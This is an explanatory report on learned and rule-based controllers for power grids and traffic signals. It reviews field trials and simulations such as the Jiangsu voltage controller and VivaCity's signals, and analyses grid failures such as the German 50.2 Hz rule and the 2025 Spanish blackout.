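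A trained network can approximate the full problem by mapping the state of the grid directly to generator settings. Developers can train the network to copy a conventional solver's answers to thousands of cases, or they can use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network outputs settings, a power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages and flows, and the reward penalizes cost and broken limits. With either method, the slow computation happens during training, and the finished network produces settings in milliseconds.

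The neural network's outputs will not balance supply and demand exactly. The policy in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Predictive Control* (2023) computes generator outputs and battery charging from the previous measurements. A program then holds those values fixed and solves the power-flow equations, leaving one generator to make up any difference. This restores the balance, but the resulting voltages and line flows can still fall outside their limits.

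Limits matter so much because the cheapest solution usually lies on one. Suppose a town needs 300 MW. A distant plant can supply power at $20 per MWh over a line rated at 200 MW, and a local plant can supply it at $50. Ignoring losses, the best plan takes 200 MW from the distant plant and 100 MW from the local one, for $9,000 an hour. A neural network that errs by 1% might assign the distant plant 198 MW, which costs an extra $60 an hour, or 202 MW, which overloads the line. The overloaded plan costs $8,940 an hour, less than the optimum, so a test that compared only costs would score it as better.

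A real line can usually carry 1% more than its limit for a while, but the operator then has less margin if another line fails. Training the network to respect a limit of 196 MW would leave room for errors of up to 4 MW, but it would cost $120 an hour, or about $1 million over a year of constant congestion. A small average error is therefore poor evidence that a network is fit for dispatch. The useful figures are how often and by how much it exceeds a limit, and the cost of the margin needed to prevent this.

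*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in simulations of the East China Grid (579 generators and more than 5,000 lines), three of the five trained agents corrected the frequency in every test case but left important lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. Each needed less than 20 milliseconds to decide, which would have left plenty of time to check the power flows before acting.

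### The voltage controller in Jiangsu

In November 2019, Diao and colleagues installed a learned voltage controller as a prototype in the control center of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid. It covered the high-voltage network of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators at five power plants.

Every five minutes, the control center's software sent the prototype the voltage and phase angle at each bus and the active and reactive power on each line. A neural network turned these readings into a voltage setpoint for each of five plants in under 20 milliseconds. It was meant to reduce transmission losses by at least 0.5% while keeping voltages between 97% and 107% of nominal and every line within its rating. Three training processes ran side by side, and the team updated them twice a week.

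The team collected 7,249 snapshots over six weeks that winter. The policy found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6%. At least one voltage had been out of range in 1,019 snapshots. The policy corrected all the violations in 1,014 of these and reduced them in the other five. At 288 decisions a day, a 99.41% success rate leaves one or two decisions a day without valid settings.

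The results were simulated. Starting from snapshots of the live grid, the same kind of power-flow program that operators use calculated what would have happened if the plants had adopted the new setpoints. Diao and colleagues wrote that a pilot was under way in which a policy would switch real capacitors and reactors to regulate voltage in a small zone.

The test was also easier than it looks. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and put 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Most test snapshots therefore probably had a copy in the training set, and nearly all had a snapshot there from five minutes earlier or later. A fairer test would use the first weeks for training and the last weeks for testing.

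The 3.6% saving is measured against losses just before the policy acted, so it does not show how the policy would compare with a good conventional optimizer. The 2025 paper on soft actor–critic control, the training method used in Jiangsu, reports tests with a more useful baseline. The provincial control center in East China where the tests took place already ran automatic voltage control around the clock, and the researchers applied the learned actions on top of it. The policy corrected every voltage violation in the test snapshots and cut losses by about 1%. This was a different and larger network, which may also help explain the smaller saving, but the 1% figure is closer to what an operator with working automatic control would gain.

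That gain has little financial value. Suppose a grid carries 100 TWh a year and loses 2% of it in transmission, and energy costs $50 per MWh. A 1% cut in losses is then worth $1 million a year, which is small compensation for even a slightly higher risk of a blackout. The better argument for a learned voltage controller is that it could correct dangerous voltages that the existing system misses.

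### A test on New England's grid model

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests operators' usual doubts about learned voltage control. The team included engineers from ISO New England, which runs the region's transmission grid. The researchers used two standard test grids, with 14 and 200 buses, and ISO New England's detailed model, which has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers. They merged buses separated only by breakers, which reduced the model to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches.

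Operators worry that a policy will fail when a line goes out of service, because the outage changes the network it was trained on. The researchers trained a policy on 20 outages of one or two elements in the New England model, then tested it on ten new outages across 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltages in a single step every time. This is a good result, but ten outages is a small sample. A grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single outages and about 5.8 million possible pairs, though operators study only the more credible ones.

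Errors in the line data hurt performance more. The researchers trained policies on models with errors in the lines' impedance, which is their resistance to alternating current, and tested them on accurate models. In the harshest case, every line had a random error of up to 20% in either direction. The policies still kept voltages in range, usually in one step, but transmission losses rose because the policies had become worse at choosing among acceptable settings. The savings reported in Jiangsu came from this same part of the task. The researchers ran this test only on the two smaller grids, so the effect of such errors on the New England model is unknown.

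The policies also tended to adjust too much equipment. On the 200-bus grid, a policy with no reward for leaving equipment alone changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. These transformers have mechanical contacts that wear with use. With the reward added, the policy made fewer adjustments and still controlled the voltage.

Shi and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and the outages they describe were disconnected lines. This evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that the results prove the method suitable for real grids. Merging the buses also left out the breakers inside substations, which operators can use to reroute power.

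### Rerouting power by switching

A typical large substation has two busbars, heavy conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect. Moving a line from one busbar to the other, which engineers call topology control, changes the paths that power can take and can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. This costs almost nothing, whereas the usual remedy is to pay one generator to produce less and another to produce more. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) explains that a substation with *N* connected elements has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible arrangements. Six elements give 64, and the number of combinations across a whole grid soon becomes too large to search.

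Operators can get much of the benefit without learned controllers. In August 2026 the US energy regulator approved a plan by the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, to reduce congestion through topology optimization. This method searches a model of the network and needs no learned policy. According to *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* (Howland, 2026), a similar approach had already saved the neighboring Midcontinent market nearly $100 million that year.

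Researchers compare learned policies for grid control on a benchmark called Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French transmission operator RTE developed and ran as a competition between 2019 and 2023. An agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps while demand and generation vary. If a line stays overloaded, the simulator disconnects it and the power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The usual score is the number of steps before a blackout.

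The benchmark's smallest grid, with 14 substations, is now close to solved. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested agents on four-week scenarios. An agent that did nothing survived 10.5% of the time on average, and a basic reinforcement learning method survived 1.1%, so its actions made matters worse. The best agent survived 98.4%. It uses the approach of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and simulates sequences of switching actions before choosing one.

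That agent relies partly on written rules, such as one that lets it act only when a line reaches a set loading. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning is not enough. They also note that expert systems with no reinforcement learning placed in the top three several times in the competitions.

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compared learned policies with stronger baselines on three grids. The paper's own policy acts only when a line is close to its limit. One network predicts the worst line loading after each possible action and uses this to make a shortlist, and a second network helps choose from it. On the two smaller grids, the baseline was a simple rule that simulates every available action one step ahead and takes the best. On the largest, it was LJN, a specialized agent that adapts a winning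 competition entry and adds hand-written safety rules.

| Grid | Plain learned policy, % of rival's score | Dogoulis and Cordy's policy, % of rival's score | Decision time, their policy | Decision time, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 84 | 100 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 76 | 95 | 0.9 ms | 184 ms |
| Based on a 118-bus system | 17 | 62 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

The new learned policy performed much better than plain reinforcement learning but never beat LJN. On the largest grid, where a simulated attacker could disconnect up to three lines at once, it lasted about 36 hours of a one-week test, while LJN lasted about 60. Part of the gap arose because the learned policy could make only one change at a time, although the benchmark allowed several. Each grid had only five test weeks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

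The learned policy's main advantage was speed, which matters little when an operator acts every five minutes. The operator can easily wait 184 milliseconds for a rule that simulates every option, and can check each forecast behind the rule's choice. Speed would matter more on a national grid with thousands of substations, where simulating every action and checking it against possible outages could take too long. A learned policy could shortlist actions there for a conventional simulator to check.

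*RL2Grid* (2025) finds that existing learning methods struggle with the hard physical limits and long planning horizons of grid operation. It is a harder benchmark, designed with the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany, and it adds safety limits and rules of thumb from control rooms.

### Advice before control

As of December 2026, there is no clear public record of a transmission operator letting a learned policy dispatch generators or switch lines without approval. The closest candidate is the pilot with capacitors and reactors that Diao and colleagues mentioned in 2020 without giving results. The later paper from East China describes a power-flow check before any action takes effect and reports results only from simulation.

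Operators say openly that they are keeping people in charge. PJM runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and its chief strategy officer writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Khan lists uses including forecasting, planning outages, assessing transformers and training operators. PJM already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants.

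Other recent projects also stop short of controlling the grid. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for connecting new plants and customers. Brookhaven Lab leads a project to simulate a billion planning scenarios in 24 hours, and PNNL (2026) describes a planned national platform that would support operators in real time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by the software vendor OATI, describes three deployments moving from pilot to production, but a tool can run in a control room without having authority to operate breakers.

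Grid operators adopted learned models for forecasting first, partly because forecasting errors are easy to find and contain. Operators can check a forecast against actual demand a day later. The forecast only feeds an optimizer that still enforces the grid's limits, and reserve generation covers moderate errors, but neither safeguard protects against a bad switching command.

The next step up in risk is to let the agent give advice, which a person or a program can reject. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), an early plan for learned grid control, has the agent suggest an action with its expected result, and the grid carries it out only after a supervisor verifies it. The software was meant to assist operators first and run the grid later. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020) likewise presents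 its agent as a source of suggestions. The agent got through 965 of 1,000 simulated weeks on a 14-bus grid. That is respectable for an adviser, but an agent acting alone at that rate would fail about once every 29 weeks.

Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable output is also holding back wider use of AI. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it did and why. Operators have to explain their decisions to regulators after a blackout, so being able to trace those decisions matters more for switching commands than for maintenance lists.

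Having a person approve every control action can take too much work. Google's data center operators found it laborious to apply recommendations by hand, and a voltage controller like the one in Jiangsu would produce 288 sets of setpoints a day. An operator who has to approve all of them may soon stop reading them closely. An automatic power-flow check could screen most of them and leave the unusual ones to the operator.

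In the seconds after a large generator fails, operators have no time to approve control actions. A learned controller responding to the failure would have to act alone from its first day in service, so the evidence for its safety would have to come from earlier tests and from limits that other equipment enforces. Learned control is therefore likely to be used for slower tasks first, even though its ability to respond in milliseconds would be most useful in faster ones.

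## Traffic signals

Learned controllers have gone further at road junctions than on power grids, and several have changed real traffic lights without a person approving each change. The most dangerous command is a green light for two streams of traffic that cross, which equipment in the roadside cabinet can detect without a forecast or a model. Most other bad decisions cause delay. The benefit of learning is harder to establish because many signals already respond to traffic.

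### From clocks to coordinated networks

The simplest signals run on a clock. Engineers count the traffic, choose a cycle length and divide the cycle into phases, which are greens for movements that do not conflict. They store separate plans for the morning peak, the weekend and so on. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GuideLight*, give a standard formula for the cycle length in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

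*L* is the time lost in each cycle while the lights change. *Y* is the sum, over the phases, of the busiest lane's flow divided by the maximum flow that lane could discharge. When *L* is 12 seconds, the formula gives a cycle of 77 seconds for a *Y* of 0.7 and 115 seconds for a *Y* of 0.8. Traffic that is 14% heavier therefore needs a cycle 50% longer, and a signal that follows a time-of-day schedule cannot make that adjustment on an unexpectedly busy day.

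Actuated control adds detectors, usually cameras or wire loops in the road. A green light might last at least 8 seconds, gain 3 seconds for each vehicle that crosses the detector, and end when a gap appears or after 40 seconds. These are fixed rules, and an engineer with the settings and the detector log can work out why any green ended. MOVA, a British system for individual junctions, uses a more elaborate calculation to decide when to end each green.

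Adaptive systems also adjust the timing plan itself. The two best known are SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Australia. They change the cycle length, how it is divided among the phases, and the offset between neighboring junctions, which lets a group of cars meet one green after another. Neither needs a neural network. SCATS uses written rules that lengthen the cycle in steps when traffic is light, quickly as it builds, and slowly near a maximum. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems depend on a central computer, whose failure can disrupt coordination across much of a network.

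Systems such as SCOOT also need upkeep. VivaCity, a British company that sells traffic sensors and a learned signal controller, writes in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* that SCOOT's performance often declines by up to 30% over time and that many authorities cannot afford to recalibrate it. VivaCity is a competitor, but the figure still matters when interpreting its own results.

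### The max-pressure rule

A short formula can also coordinate junctions without a central computer. Max-pressure control began as a method for routing data through radio networks, and traffic researchers adapted it about 20 years later. Each junction compares the queues waiting to enter a road with the queues already on that road:

$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_{p} r(m,p)\,x(m,p), \qquad P_{\phi} = \sum_{(l,m)\in\phi} c(l,m)\,w(l,m)$$

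Here *x*(*l*,*m*) is the number of vehicles on road *l* waiting to enter road *m*, *r*(*m*,*p*) is the share of traffic on road *m* that goes on to road *p*, and *c* is the rate at which a queue discharges on green. The sum *P* is the pressure of phase *φ*, and the controller gives the green to the phase with the highest pressure.

Suppose a junction has two approaches, each letting one vehicle through every two seconds of green. The northbound approach has 20 vehicles waiting and 16 queuing on the road ahead. The eastbound approach has 12 waiting and 2 ahead. If everyone drives straight on at the next junction, the pressures are 0.5 × (20 − 16) = 2 northbound and 0.5 × (12 − 2) = 5 eastbound, so eastbound traffic gets the green although its queue is shorter. Ten seconds later, five vehicles have crossed. If no others have arrived and the next signal is still red, the eastbound approach has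 7 waiting and 7 ahead, so its pressure is zero and northbound traffic gets the green. A rule that served the longest queue would have let northbound traffic go first, sending vehicles into a road where 16 were already queuing.

Max-pressure has a mathematical guarantee that few learned controllers can match. If any way of running the signals could keep the queues from growing forever, max-pressure will do so too, without a forecast of demand. The proof takes the sum of the squares of all the queues, written |*X*|², and bounds its expected change from one step to the next:

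$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|X(t+1)|^2 - |X(t)|^2 \,\big|\, X(t)\,\big] \le k - \varepsilon\,|X(t)|$$

When the queues are long, the right-hand side is negative, so they tend to shrink. Averaging over a long period shows that the mean of |*X*| cannot exceed *k*/*ε*. The constant *ε* reflects spare capacity and approaches zero as demand nears the network's capacity, so the queues are guaranteed to be finite on average but can still be very long.

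The proof also assumes that queues take up no space, that every turning movement has its own queue, and that the share of traffic turning each way is known and constant. The first assumption is the most troublesome because a real queue can fill its road and block the junction behind it, so that a green light there lets no vehicles through. One later version weights vehicles by their position and keeps the guarantee when roads inside the network have limited space, but still lets queues at the edge grow without limit. Real signals also lose time at every change, while the radio networks for which the rule was invented lose almost none.

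Max-pressure control has produced modest gains in the field. In one trial reported by Al Asif and colleagues, a version that relies on travel-time data cut travel times by 4% compared with optimized fixed timings. A related controller generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia compared with fixed timings. Neither trial tested the original max-pressure rule, because both controllers kept a set order of phases and the second ignored queues on the road ahead. Other researchers have used learning to tune max-pressure while keeping the formula readable.

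### Fitting a policy inside the cabinet

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, designed a learned policy around the phase structure of ordinary American signal controllers. These controllers have eight phases, one for each through movement and left turn, arranged in two rings of four. One phase from each ring can be green at the same time, but a barrier prevents main-street and cross-street phases from being green together. Of the 28 possible pairs of phases, only eight are compatible. The policy can choose only from those eight, so it cannot learn to request green for both streets at once.

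The policy receives the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. Timing rules then restrict when it can act. Each green has a minimum length, which matters most to pedestrians. A pedestrian walking at 1.1 meters a second needs about 13 seconds to cross a 14-meter road, so a green that pedestrians share cannot end after five seconds. A clearance interval of yellow and then red on all sides lets vehicles leave the junction before the next green. Both phases on one side of the barrier must end before either phase on the other side can start.

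Kwesiga and colleagues enforce these rules by masking. The network gives each action *a* a score *z*, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first action is currently forbidden, the software replaces its score with a huge negative number. The action's probability falls to practically zero, and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. The network may still give the forbidden action the highest score, but the software never selects it.

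Other designs leave fewer decisions to the learned policy. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon built a test environment where the policy picks a compatible set of movements and the simulator inserts the yellow light. Jiang and colleagues point out that most installed controllers accept only a fixed order of phases. Their policy keeps that order and can only lengthen a phase by five seconds, shorten it by five seconds or leave it unchanged. A mask removes the option to lengthen when the cycle reaches its maximum length and the option to shorten when it reaches its minimum. Drivers see a familiar sequence, but the policy cannot skip an empty approach.

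A field experiment in Chattanooga, Tennessee, shows how such a controller can connect to existing equipment. In *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*, Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022) used model predictive control, not a learned policy, to retime the signals at four junctions over four lunchtimes in June 2021. About every four minutes, their software calculated how to divide the signal cycle, checked that the signal controllers could accept the new timings, and sent them. It restored the old timings at the end of each session.

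The final safeguard in an American signal cabinet is the conflict monitor, a device separate from the controller. It measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps, so it responds to the lights that are showing, not to the controller's commands. A technician programs it with the pairs of movements that may be green together. If any other pair is green for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the junction flashing, usually either red on every approach, or yellow on the main road and red on the side road. The junction normally keeps flashing until a technician resets the monitor. Newer monitors also react to a yellow that is too short.

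Two conflicting greens are dangerous in any traffic, so the monitor doesn't need a forecast, unlike a check on water temperatures or line loads. It only compares the lamps with a short, readable list of signal combinations. A learned policy can still cause delay, but a correctly wired and programmed monitor keeps it from holding conflicting greens.

Delay can be dangerous. A policy could leave a side street on red for ten minutes without triggering the monitor, and some drivers would eventually run the light. A queue on an exit ramp can reach the highway, so the Chattanooga team watched one ramp by camera throughout the experiment. These hazards need their own safeguards, such as a maximum wait for each movement or a detector that forces a green when the ramp fills. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK* describes a safeguard of this general kind, a separate controller that enforces all the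 safety requirements on a learned policy for a simulated street in Bremerhaven, Germany.

### Training for one kind of traffic

Kwesiga and colleagues tested their policy against actuated control at a simulated junction. They trained one model on traffic pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. They optimized the actuated signals separately for each test pattern, which is more tuning than many real signals get. On pattern A, both learned models reduced average delay for every movement, by 11 to 32%.

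The researchers then tested both models on patterns that neither had been trained on. They measured the difference between two patterns on a scale where 0 means identical.

| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the closest of A, B and C | Model trained on A | Model trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Less delay for every movement | Less delay for every movement |
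| E | 0.22 | 0.21 | Less delay for most movements | Less delay for most movements |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | More delay for eastbound traffic | Less delay for most movements |

The single-pattern model failed on D because it had learned a sequence and timing that did not suit the new eastbound flow. Failure under unfamiliar conditions is a general problem for learned controllers, and here more varied training largely solved it. But D was a less demanding test for the second model, since it resembled one of that model's training patterns much more closely than it resembled A. The experiment supports training on a wide range of traffic, but it is weaker evidence that such training would prepare a controller for a road closure or a stadium emptying, which might resemble nothing in the training set.

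Even the better model slightly increased delay for the left turns out of the side street on pattern D, each of which carried about 60 vehicles an hour. This happened because the reward counts total delay. Making 60 drivers wait 20 seconds longer adds 1,200 vehicle-seconds, which is less than the 1,400 saved when 700 drivers on the main road each wait two seconds less. An engineer who considers that trade unfair has to change the reward or add a limit on waiting, because more training would only make the policy better at maximizing the same reward.

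Training took 5,000 simulated hours, or about seven months of continuous traffic, although the varied model improved little after about 1,250. Few cities would let a policy train that long on real traffic. The simulation was also simplified in ways that could favor the learned policy. It had no right turns, used default driver behavior, and gave the policy an exact count of vehicles in every lane. Some of the 11 to 32% improvement may therefore come from the policy having better information than the actuated signals. Kwesiga and colleagues kept demand between about half the junction's capacity and slightly above it, because outside that range minimum or maximum green times determine most of the timing and leave any controller little to improve.

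### What the gain is measured against

Reported gains from learned controllers are smaller against actuated signals than against fixed timings. Ault and Sharon cite one study in which delay fell by up to 73% compared with fixed timings, and another that found an improvement of up to 19.4% over an actuated controller. They also found that several algorithms presented as the best available did poorly on realistic street layouts. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) simulated a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, and cut delay by 4.9 to 19.9% compared with actuated signals, depending on the time of day.

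Adaptive systems such as SCOOT leave even less room for improvement. In a test with number-plate records from Suzhou, China, a learned controller performed 22% better than a time-of-day plan but only 3.9% better than SCOOT had on the same roads. If both figures use the same measure, SCOOT was already about 19% better than the time-of-day plan. The remaining difference is uncertain too, because SCOOT's result came from a field experiment and the learned controller's appears to come from a model fitted to the records.

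A city with old fixed timings could gain a lot from a learned controller, but also from detectors and a conventional adaptive system. Google's Green Light is a cheaper option that recommends changes to existing timings for city engineers to apply.

### Signals that have run on learned control

A company and an applied research institute ran the early trials of reinforcement learning for traffic signals and announced them largely in press releases and trade magazines. Academic reviewers probably missed the trials for that reason. Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* (2022) that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed reinforcement learning for traffic signals, and Jiang and colleagues repeated the error in 2024.

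VivaCity's controller went live in Greater Manchester in early 2020, according to Traffic Technology Today (2020), and was running three neighboring junctions in Salford by that September. The company trained the policy in a simulation calibrated with data from its own cameras. A year later, a single policy had controlled five junctions along a main road. In a test against the existing control at another junction, the system ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring. VivaCity reported early reductions of 30% in journey time on key routes. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public body, says the Manchester trials eventually covered 15 junctions and reports a 23% reduction at one junction in Salford.

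Fraunhofer IOSB-INA ran a learned controller at one junction in Lemgo, Germany. The institute's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* announced the end of the 30-month project in August 2022 and called it a world first, although Manchester's signals had gone live two years earlier. The institute reports that travel time fell by about 10%.

The most informative comparison took place in Cambridge, England, where VivaCity's learned controller was tested against a recently recalibrated version of MOVA. One test site, the Robin Hood junction, already ran on MOVA and carried every mode of transport. Connecting Cambridgeshire concludes that the learned controller managed congestion as well as MOVA, and VivaCity claims a reduction in local journey time of only 1%, compared with the 23 to 30% it had reported in Manchester. The two cities had different junctions and previous control systems, so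 recalibration may not explain the whole gap, but the results are consistent with VivaCity's remark about how far neglected signals decline.

Pedestrians benefited more. VivaCity reports that they spent 30% less time waiting in Cambridge when the controller gave them priority. It is unclear how that priority affected drivers, or how much of the benefit depended on using a learned controller. The cameras could detect crowds at the crossing, which wire loops in the road cannot, but a written rule could also use the camera counts to give pedestrians a green signal sooner.

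Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, used a small language model to control signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. They trained it first on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved or corrected the answer, and then by reinforcement learning on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. They report that average queues fell by more than 5% and that operators' workload for planning phases and handling incidents fell by more than half. The model writes out its reasoning before it picks a phase, so investigators can read it afterwards, though it may not reflect what determined the choice. The model can pick only from a list of phases without conflicting movements.

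None of these trials reports delays for quiet side streets, where Kwesiga and colleagues found the losses in simulation. Average journey time can fall despite these losses because few vehicles use those streets. A city that tries a learned controller should therefore publish the longest waits for each movement and each pedestrian crossing alongside the average.

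## How fixed rules fail and how learned controllers fail

Engineers often prefer fixed rules because they expect them to fail predictably. Fixed rules do so only if a reviewer can list the ways the equipment can fail, each failure has a known safe state, and a technician can test the trigger for that state. The conflict monitor in an American traffic signal cabinet easily meets these conditions. It guards against a short list of lamp faults, its safe state is flashing signals at the junction, and a technician can test it by putting voltage on two conflicting green circuits and checking whether the flashing starts.

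Power grids are a harder test because thousands of devices may follow the same rule at the same moment. In Germany, Virginia and Spain, settings that made sense for one device caused trouble for the whole grid once enough devices used them.

### Solar inverters and 50.2 Hz

From 2005–06, German rules required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, according to Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. This included the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Switching off was the safe response for a single inverter, because if a street lost its connection to the main grid while its solar panels kept running, wires that a repair crew expected to be dead could still be live. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of transmission operators, reports that local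 generators often detected a lost connection by checking for an unusual frequency.

But frequency is nearly the same from Portugal to Poland, so a surplus of power on the main grid would trip every inverter at once. Solar power was negligible when the rule was introduced, but by mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of it, some 70% on the low-voltage network. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that about 9 GW could have shut down together, and Döring's worst case is 14 GW. The European grid held reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. A surplus of 1 GW could therefore have become a shortage of 8 GW within moments. The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during disturbances in 2003 and 2006, but there was too little solar power then for the rule to matter.

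Because the inverters shared a published threshold, analysts could find the problem before it caused a blackout, just by adding up the capacity set to disconnect at that frequency. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum on network technology, estimated that about 315,000 systems had to be changed, most of which needed a visit. The work would take three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €210 to €560 per system. Some inverters would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, much as generators do under droop control. Others would still cut off suddenly, but at frequencies that differed between inverter types.

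Other small generators had a worse setting for low grid frequency. BMWi reports that plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would have shut down at 49.5 Hz, when the grid is already short of power.

### Data centers that counted to three

Many data centers in Virginia had a control that counted dips in the grid voltage. Typically, after three dips in a minute, the site moved to its backup supply and stayed there until someone switched it back. This is a sensible precaution for a single site, because its batteries are meant to last only through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts, and repeated dips suggest that more may follow. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centers at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a transfer to battery costs nothing, while a dropped rack of servers "costs everything".

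The power line in this case also had a fixed rule. Many line faults, such as a lightning flashover, clear by themselves, so protective equipment opens the line and then tries closing it again. On July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed permanently on a 230 kV line set to make three such attempts at each end. NERC, which sets North American grid reliability standards, describes the result in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of data-center load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours, out of about 1,500 MW lost in all.

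Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors. The line's reclosing rule and the data centers' counting rule would each have passed if tested separately. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the two sequences, which belonged to different companies. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, and that the industry had copied its designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with the grid.

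Explaining how a rule fails does little good until someone with the authority to change the rule acts on the explanation. NERC published its explanation in January 2025, but another 1,500 MW dropped off that February, and a much larger loss followed on July 22, 2026, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. This time a single fault, which the grid's protection cleared correctly, drove off nearly 3,000 MW. The voltage then rose and drove off a second wave of data centers, bringing the total drop in demand to about 3,800 MW. That November, PJM asked the federal energy regulator to approve rules for keeping such loads connected, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand* (2026).

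### Fixed power factor in Spain

Power plants can lower the grid's voltage by absorbing reactive power and raise it by supplying reactive power. Until recently, Spanish wind and solar plants had to do this in a fixed ratio to their output, called a fixed power factor. The think tank Agora Energiewende traces this requirement to a 2014 royal decree.

The arrangement suits a single plant on a local line. A plant that sends out active power *P* and reactive power *Q* through a line with resistance *R* and reactance *X* changes the voltage *V* at its connection by roughly

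$$\Delta V \approx \frac{RP + XQ}{V}$$

If the plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to its output, so that *Q* = −*kP*, the voltage change becomes (*R* − *kX*)*P*/*V*. Setting *k* to *R*/*X* makes this zero at any output. The plant cancels its own effect on the voltage without measuring it, and neighboring plants cannot work against each other.

On Spain's national grid, a fixed rule tied the reactive power that solar and wind plants absorbed to the real power they generated, so the plants did not respond to voltage changes that came from elsewhere. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce surplus reactive power, and around midday on April 28, 2025, Spain depended partly on these plants to absorb it. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes how their absorption fell in proportion while the voltage was already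 rising. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a 500 MW cut removes about 100 Mvar of absorption. A plant that regulated voltage would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped because of high voltage and cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and another 928 MW within the next two seconds. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:24 the grid had lost its last link with the rest of Europe, and more than 50 million people had no electricity.

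Fixed power factor was only one of the causes. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) also cites conventional generators that did too little to control voltage, and a very narrow margin between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnect. Operators had also connected only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, and had no time to connect the rest by hand.

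Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, in which disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. When the voltage is too high, disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

The panel also found plants whose protective relays tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed, some with no time delay. A reviewer who had read only the grid code would have expected these plants to stay connected. A fixed rule is auditable in practice only if someone checks the equipment's settings.

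The three cases support a narrower claim than the usual one about how predictably fixed rules fail. A fixed rule can fail predictably for one device, but the safe state for that device is often disconnection, and thousands of devices disconnecting at once is also a hazard. Analysts can calculate that hazard in advance if they know the settings, the number of devices and the other rules in play. Analysts in Germany did so in time.

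### Outside the training data

The German rule became a problem because the grid had changed since the rule was written. Learned controllers are similarly vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions they operate in and those in their training data.

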